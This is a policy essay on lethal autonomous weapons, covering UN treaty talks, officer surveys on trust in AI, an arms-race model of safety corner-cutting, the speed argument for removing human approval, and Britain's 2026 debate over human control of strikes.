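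The conference gave the experts two years to "elaborate" rather than "negotiate" an instrument. Its president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a German account of the talks, reports that the United States had wanted five years. The experts will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding agreement was "still open", Anews reported. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

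### Why some states resist

Russia's delegate told the September meeting that the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that there was no convincing case for further restrictions. Russia accepts that humans should control such weapons, but wants each state to decide how. In March, Pakistan had answered similar arguments by saying that a safeguard should be judged by whether it meets the challenges of this century, not by whether its wording already appears in the law.

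Governments disagree about what existing law requires of them, so they may object even to a sentence meant only to repeat an existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can foresee or limit. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, accepted the September text only on the understanding that it created no new obligations. It also said that the experts' work should not become a step towards a treaty. A state that thinks this way has reason to object to a new term even in a non-binding text, because later negotiators might turn it into a rule.

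Critics of a ban can also argue that nobody knows how to define or check unpredictability. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* supports a ban but concedes that predictability is a matter of degree and that states may differ over how much risk to accept. The essay describes a walking robot that carries explosives to a set of coordinates. Before it arrives, the military outpost there becomes a makeshift hospital. The robot works as designed, but the result is a disaster that its users did not expect. A treaty would have to say whether this robot counts as an unpredictable weapon and, if it does, whether many cruise missiles do too.

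Negotiators could set a maximum error rate instead, but measuring a weapon's error rate might take thousands of realistic trials. The weapon's owner would also have to show other governments the results, which could reveal its weaknesses to an enemy. Türkiye has already said that nothing in the September text should require states to share source code or training data.

Another objection to a ban is that governments could cheat. The difference between a weapon that waits for approval and one that does not may be a few lines of code, which a government could remove before an inspection and restore afterwards. This objection is hard to reconcile with the claim that armed forces do not want unpredictable weapons, because a government would gain nothing by cheating to keep weapons it did not want. A government that fears cheating must believe either that some of these weapons are useful or that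 a rival will wrongly think they are.

Some states may want to keep their options open. Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce the harm that war does to civilians. India warned against stigmatising new technology and said that states "inhabit different security realities". In its targeting doctrine of April 2026, the Pentagon also accepted that American forces may one day need completely autonomous systems. These governments may fear that a ban written for unpredictable weapons would also cover useful ones, and their positions do not show that they want weapons they cannot predict.

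The Pentagon's own directive requires tests to show that autonomous weapons will work as anticipated, so the United States cannot easily argue that predictability is impossible to assess or that armed forces have no use for it. But the directive lets American officials decide how much risk is acceptable and waive their reviews in an emergency. Under a treaty, other governments could accuse the United States of judging wrongly. The simplest explanation of the American position is that the government wants predictable weapons but also wants to decide for itself whether they are predictable enough.

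The ICRC's other proposals make the failure to agree on a treaty harder to interpret. A government willing to give up unpredictable weapons might still refuse a treaty that also bans using accurate ones to target people. The deletion of the predictability wording in September is better evidence, because that wording was directly about predictability and the text was not binding. The deletion counts against the idea that a ban would be easy to agree on, but it does not show that armed forces have stopped caring whether their weapons are predictable.

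### The conditions for a successful ban

In a 2022 study for the think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compared past attempts to control weapons and drew lessons for artificial intelligence. They asked whether states want restraint, which depends on how useful and how horrible a weapon seems, and whether states can achieve it. Restraint is easier to achieve if the line between permitted and forbidden weapons is clear, if states can comply and check on each other, and if only a few of them have to cooperate. Simple rules such as "no gas" have tended to hold better than rules with many exceptions.

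The table applies these conditions to two of the ICRC's proposals.

| Condition | Ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons | Ban on autonomous weapons that target people |
|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Largely met, if the ban catches only unpredictable weapons | Not met for armies that need to fight infantry with fewer soldiers |
| Perceived horribleness | Partly met, mostly because of possible harm to civilians | Largely met, since many people object to machines killing humans |
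| Clear line | Not met, because predictability is a matter of degree | Mostly met, apart from weapons that attack vehicles with people inside |
| Ability to comply | Doubtful, because a state may not know that its weapon is unpredictable | Met, because a state can choose which targets its weapons look for |
| Ability to check | Not met | Mostly not met, though captured software may reveal the intended targets |
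| Few states needed | Not met | Not met |

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be much easier to define than a ban on unpredictable ones. But it would also require armed forces to give up more, since they may want weapons that target people.

The condition about compliance shows a weakness in a ban. Like self-interest, a ban will not stop a force that trusts misleading test results. A treaty could still help if it required proper tests and independent reviews. The July draft did call for testing in realistic and varied conditions.

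The number of states that would have to cooperate is also a problem. Under Scharre and Lamberth's conditions, nuclear arms control needs the cooperation of only a handful of governments, but cheap computers and civilian drones put simple autonomous weapons within reach of many more. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Mother Jones, says that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or build them. Supporters of a treaty see this as a reason to hurry, while opponents can reply that such groups would ignore a treaty.

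### What supporters of a treaty reply

Supporters of a treaty answer that states can begin negotiating before they settle every definition. Norway argued in September that negotiators could resolve the remaining disputes during the negotiations, with technical experts meeting alongside them. Austria said another round of discussion would not settle anything. The law of war already relies on judgements of degree, since no treaty sets the number of civilian deaths that counts as excessive.

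They can also point out that a ban may work without inspectors. One of the CCW's protocols prohibits blinding lasers, and outsiders who document injuries can help to enforce it by shaming violators. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* warns that this would be harder with autonomy. A laser injury can prove what caused it, but the wreck of a drone may look the same whether or not a person approved the attack. The essay suggests that states instead ban autonomous weapons broadly and allow exceptions, such as for missile defences. Whoever wanted an exception would have to show that people could control the weapon. It also suggests starting with weapons that almost every government should oppose, such as autonomous ones able to launch nuclear warheads.

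If the CCW's members cannot agree, supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without the states that object, as happened with antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. Singapore doubts that a treaty would be effective if the states most able to build autonomous weapons stayed out, and South Africa warned in September against moving the talks to another forum. Supporters hope that a treaty would stigmatise the weapons even among states that refused to sign. Stigma would take longer to influence Russia or the United States than a treaty they had joined, but neither has yet agreed to negotiate one.

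## Whether rivalry overrides caution

An armed force may distrust an unpredictable weapon but still field it for fear that a rival will field one first. Whether it does depends on how strong the distrust is and how much the force would lose by waiting. Surveys and experiments give the most direct evidence of the distrust, although participants are not under fire and lose nothing by being careful.

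### What officers and cadets say

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers at that college and the navy's, the group that future generals and admirals come from. Each officer read nine accounts of a new AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). The accounts varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's accuracy, its autonomy, the number of civilians it killed and which other countries had adopted it. Nearly 100 officers gave over 800 ratings, but Lushenko warns that the sample does not represent the American armed forces (Lushenko 2024, *Trust but verify*).

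Lushenko used "trust" to mean an expectation that the technology would reliably perform as intended, so asking officers about trust was close to asking how predictable they thought the technology was. The table converts some of the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 0.70 |
| Lowest accuracy in the survey | 0.59 |
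| Human and machine share control | 0.68 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Officers trusted full autonomy less than shared control, and still less when the machine carried out strikes. But a rating of 0.59 is above the midpoint of the trust scale, so this is mild caution. Civilian deaths reduced trust far more. The highest number lowered it by 0.31 compared with almost none, while full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with shared control. These officers gave civilian harm considerable weight, at least in their responses, although one would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers.

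Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no measurable difference to the officers' trust. Some even felt less confident if a rival had it, and one pointed out that China might also have developed ways to counter it.

Rivalry could still lead officers to accept weapons they do not trust. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports a separate experiment at the two colleges that asked about support as well as trust. Officers supported battlefield technologies under machine supervision more than they trusted them. Lushenko thinks officers may feel obliged to accept such technologies because army and navy plans rely on them. Officers who worried about falling behind other countries also trusted AI more, but the worry may not have caused the trust, since people who already believe in a technology have more reason to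 fear missing out on it.

The American public seems to respond to rivals similarly. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48 per cent opposed developing AI weapons and 39 per cent supported it. Opinions changed when the pollsters asked people to suppose another country was developing such weapons.

Younger officers may be less cautious. In November 2023 Lushenko put his questions to nearly 500 American students training to become officers. They trusted the technology more than the war college officers did, and were more willing to accept a system that misidentified targets if it contributed greatly to the mission.

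An older Australian survey points the other way. In 2019, Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt asked trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy about serving alongside robots, for *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Most of the 800 who took part were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with the most independent machines, according to the Canberra Times' *The robot warriors defence trainees are unwilling to serve with*. The results may differ because of what the survey asked, since a person can trust a weapon in general and still not want to serve alongside it. The Australians also answered before the war in Ukraine made armed drones familiar.

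### How people use a machine's advice

Experiments can show how people use a machine's advice, which may differ from what they say about it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. They had seven or ten seconds to look at the shape of the wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and the cadets could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who did the same task in 2022.

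In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer because of the AI 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians. But both groups rejected correct advice about equally often (44.4 per cent for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the civilians). In some of these cases, people may simply have been sure of their first answer.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the cadets' resistance to bad advice. The cadets also knew more about AI, and they took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for knowledge of AI and skill at the task. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a study of 9,000 adults, found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much. People who knew almost nothing were warier,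 and people who knew a lot judged it more accurately. A unit that has just received a new AI weapon may therefore be among the most likely to rely on it too much.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively (8.5 per cent of the time) as when it was still in testing (4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-judged trust. But the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so the supposedly well-tested adviser was no more accurate. The cadets were right to consider testing, but they had no way to check what they were told about it. Soldiers given a weapon with an undeserved reputation for thorough testing are in the same position.

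None of these studies shows what people would do in combat. Lushenko acknowledges that a survey cannot reproduce anxiety or lack of sleep. The US Army used Patriot's automatic mode in the Gulf War despite its earlier instructions to crews, which suggests that danger can quickly weaken an official rule.

### Doubts among Chinese experts

Many Chinese defence experts have misgivings about military AI similar to those of American officers, according to Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If only the Americans were cautious, they might fear that a less careful rival would take advantage of their caution. The Chinese experts worry that untrustworthy AI could attack friendly forces, kill civilians or start a war, and that it might be less effective. According to CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, Bresnick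 reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles, and many of the experts feared rapid and uncontrollable escalation, even to nuclear war.

People who write academic articles do not usually decide what an army buys. CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* describes a later study of 2,857 AI-related Chinese defence contract notices from 2023 and 2024. Many of these contracts may not involve weapons, but they show that the experts' doubts have not stopped China from buying military AI on a large scale. Chinese leaders may also distrust their own officers, and if so, they could consider software more predictable.

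### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how competition can make teams less cautious. The teams are racing to build the first very powerful AI; they are not armed forces buying weapons. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster for everyone.

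Suppose two teams know each other's skill, one leads by 0.2, and each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the other team can win by choosing just under 0.4. The leader therefore has to cut its safety, and the other team can keep undercutting it until the leader reaches 0.2. At that point the other team cannot win even with no safety, so the leader wins with an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

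Less hostility makes the race safer. If each team values a safe victory by the other half as much as its own, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4. The other team could still win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, but that would be worth just under 0.2 to it, while letting the leader win is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2. The chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can increase the danger, particularly if taking risks matters more than skill. Information can increase it too, because teams that know they are in a close race cut more corners than teams that might be far ahead. Suppose that the teams are fully hostile and that each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. If there are two teams and neither knows its own skill or its rival's, both do best to choose a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster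 is 70 per cent. A third team would lower the best choice to 0.2 and raise the chance to 80 per cent. If there are two teams and both skills are known to both, the average lead is 0.2 and the average chance of disaster is also 80 per cent.

The model assumes a single prize that goes entirely to the winner, but in most arms races, the second force to field a weapon still gets some benefit from it. The model also assumes that a disaster harms every team equally, whereas a faulty weapon mostly harms the people near it.

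### A two-player weapons race

A second invented example fits weapons better. Two rival forces, A and B, can each field a new swarm now or test it for six more months. As in the earlier example about the Pentagon, testing lowers the chance of a serious accident from 10 to 2 per cent, and a force whose swarm has such an accident loses 500 points. A force that fields the swarm while its rival is still testing gains 60 points, and the rival loses 60. The table gives the expected result for A, then for B.

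| | B tests | B fields now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | −10, −10 | −70, 10 |
| A fields now | 10, −70 | −50, −50 |

If B tests, A gets 10 by fielding now and −10 by testing. If B fields now, A gets −50 by fielding now and −70 by testing. A is better off fielding now in both cases, and so is B. Each therefore ends up with −50, although each would have had −10 if both had tested. Both forces in this example fully understand the danger, so caution alone does not prevent the race.

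The result depends mainly on the size of the lead. Fielding early adds 40 points of expected accident harm, so it is justified if the lead is worth 60 points but not if it is worth 30. With a lead worth 30, each force would test first regardless of what the other did. In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon put the risks of moving too slowly above those of imperfect AI, in effect claiming that the lead is worth more than the extra risk.

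The example also assumes that each force chooses once, without seeing what the other does. If each could watch the other's tests and catch up quickly, neither would need to hurry. Information would then reduce the danger, unlike in the race model, because each force would learn whether its rival was cutting corners, not just who was ahead.

The states that left the mine treaty in 2025 and 2026 were also reacting to a rival that had never accepted its limits. Their withdrawals only partly support the race argument, because their armies know fairly well how mines work and wanted them mainly for defence.

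### Whether a faulty weapon is worth racing for

One objection to the race argument is that a weapon that fails its user gives no lead. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, argued that teams would have to make their AI safe in at least some respects to be effective in the real world. The Chinese experts who expect untrustworthy AI to be less effective in war make a similar point. In the weapons example, if faults halved the lead from 60 points to 30, both forces would go back to testing.

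The objection is convincing for faults that appear often and early. No force gains much from a swarm that usually crashes, and its operators would soon notice the problem. The objection is less convincing when a force is in a hurry and has only poor alternatives. The British were in that position at Loos, and they kept using gas even after it had blown back on their own men.

Some faults in weapons stay hidden until a war. American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which the navy had hardly ever tested with a live warhead, partly to save money. It ran about ten feet too deep, and its detonators often went off early or not at all. Crews soon complained, but the navy did not correct all the main faults until late 1943. The navy had had years of peace in which to test the torpedo, so rivalry was not to blame. Its interest in having torpedoes that worked had not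 been enough to make it look for the faults.

The people who decide when to field a weapon may also be safe from its accidents. Horowitz argues that commanders and operators have a personal motive for caution, but a minister or senior official in the capital does not share their danger. Suppose such an official rates an accident at 200 points instead of 500. Fielding early then adds only 16 points of expected harm, so a lead worth 20 points is enough to justify it. The Soviet leaders who continued the anthrax programme after the Sverdlovsk accident were far away in Moscow.

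Rare failures weaken the objection further, because a force cannot avoid a risk it does not know about. If peacetime trials leave out the conditions that cause the accident, officials might put its chance at 3 per cent instead of 10. Six more months of testing would then seem to prevent only 5 points of harm, and almost any lead would seem worth more than the testing. The US Army was overconfident about Patriot in this way before the shootdowns of 2003. A weapon with a rare fault can also be an advantage on most days, so fielding it may be rational.

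Militaries acting out of self-interest should therefore reject obviously bad weapons more reliably than weapons that usually work well but are occasionally disastrous. Testing matters most for the second kind, and competition puts the most pressure on testing time.

### The argument from speed

Competition may also push armed forces to remove people from decisions, even when the weapons are well tested. If one side lets machines decide within a second and the other waits for human approval, the slower side may lose before its operators have responded. To avoid that, it has to delegate as well. Robert Work, a former American deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond to rivals whose machines made faster but worse decisions.

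Suppose 40 drones come within range of a base's gun two minutes before they reach the base. An operator who takes ten seconds to approve each shot can approve only 12. The gun needs one second per target, so it could fire at all 40 if no approval were required. The operator could also approve the whole group at once, which keeps a person in the decision but leaves no time to check whether any of them is a friendly aircraft.

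AI can also put pressure on human judgement even when people still formally make the decisions. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites an estimate that a small army team with AI support could make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. One person checking them all would have 3.6 seconds per decision, and twenty people sharing the work would have 72 seconds, which is enough for some checks but hardly enough for an investigation.

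The argument from speed is strongest for defence against missiles and swarms, where armed forces accepted automatic fire decades ago. It is much weaker for an attack on a bridge or a fuel store, because those targets do not move. Speed also helps little if the machine picks the wrong target.

If both sides delegate decisions to machines, the machines may react to each other before anyone can stop them. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, explored this in a wargame at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Players representing the United States, China and some of their neighbours managed a future crisis in Asia with forces that included many autonomous systems. They could choose how much their machines decided without people, and some raised that level to show resolve. The speed of the machines led to escalation that the players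 had not intended.

A single game can show that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is. The players also weren't risking real lives, which may have made them more willing to hand over control. Wong and colleagues recommended more games, and thought that past accidents in which automated weapons hit friendly forces or civilians could help people foresee failures in more advanced weapons.

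The players used autonomy as a signal, which suggests a motive that has little to do with speed. A government might hand decisions to machines to make its threats harder to take back. It would then be giving up control on purpose, and a rival's caution could make the threat more effective.

Horowitz also lists speed and accidents among the ways AI could make nuclear crises less stable. But he expects people to become less likely to rely too much on machines as they gain experience, and he thinks stability will ultimately depend on whether each side could still retaliate after a nuclear attack.

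### Britain's debate in 2026

Britain is a useful test of how allies respond to this pressure because it had publicly committed itself to human involvement. Its 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2024 it told the United Nations that it had no fully autonomous weapons, did not intend to develop any, and thought no other state should.

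In late May 2026, *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, in the Financial Times, reported that ministers were re-examining whether a person must always choose the target. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop but that Britain had to be able to remove the human when required, because "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop". This is a race argument, since it depends on what rivals will do and does not claim that the machines have become more predictable. Carns also said that some British missiles could already fly ahead, identify targets and strike them, and that his views were consistent with existing policy.

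Carns was speaking in Latvia, where two Ukrainian drones had hit an oil facility three weeks earlier. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials said one theory in the Latvian military was that the drones were meant for a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by mistake, possibly because of jamming. If so, autonomous weapons had struck a friendly country. The officials said the accident had increased concern about such weapons, but discussion about relaxing the rules continued. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported similar debates in other NATO countries.

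Britain was already spending heavily on faster targeting. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* describes four-year contracts with 26 companies, announced in January 2026, to help British forces find and strike targets more quickly. In February the government began a review of its rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems, saying the rules had to suit the current threat.

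A new prime minister, Andy Burnham, continued in the same direction. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, describe an August agreement that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and a September agreement with the United States on AI and autonomy. Britain also plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. The Ukrainian data could make British systems more predictable, because target recognisers do better on scenes like those in their training data, but it would help less in a war that looked different.

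Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI, and warn that rapid investment without them could undermine the security it is meant to provide. They also report worries in Westminster that the United States could switch off technology that British forces depend on. The Pentagon has a similar worry about its own suppliers. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry would struggle to tell whether a new targeting system made more mistakes than the people it replaced.

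The British government has not formally given up human involvement. It joined the consensus in Geneva on preparing a new instrument, although it had previously considered existing law sufficient. Defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that people must remain responsible for decisions to use force and that weapons which select and attack targets must still have human involvement, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*.

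Rivalry has so far changed Britain's spending and what some of its ministers say more than its written policy. But the policy does not define what human involvement is appropriate in each context. An official could decide that a person satisfies it by approving each strike, or by choosing an area and a type of target an hour beforehand. Britain could therefore move a long way towards the weapons Carns described without changing the policy's wording.
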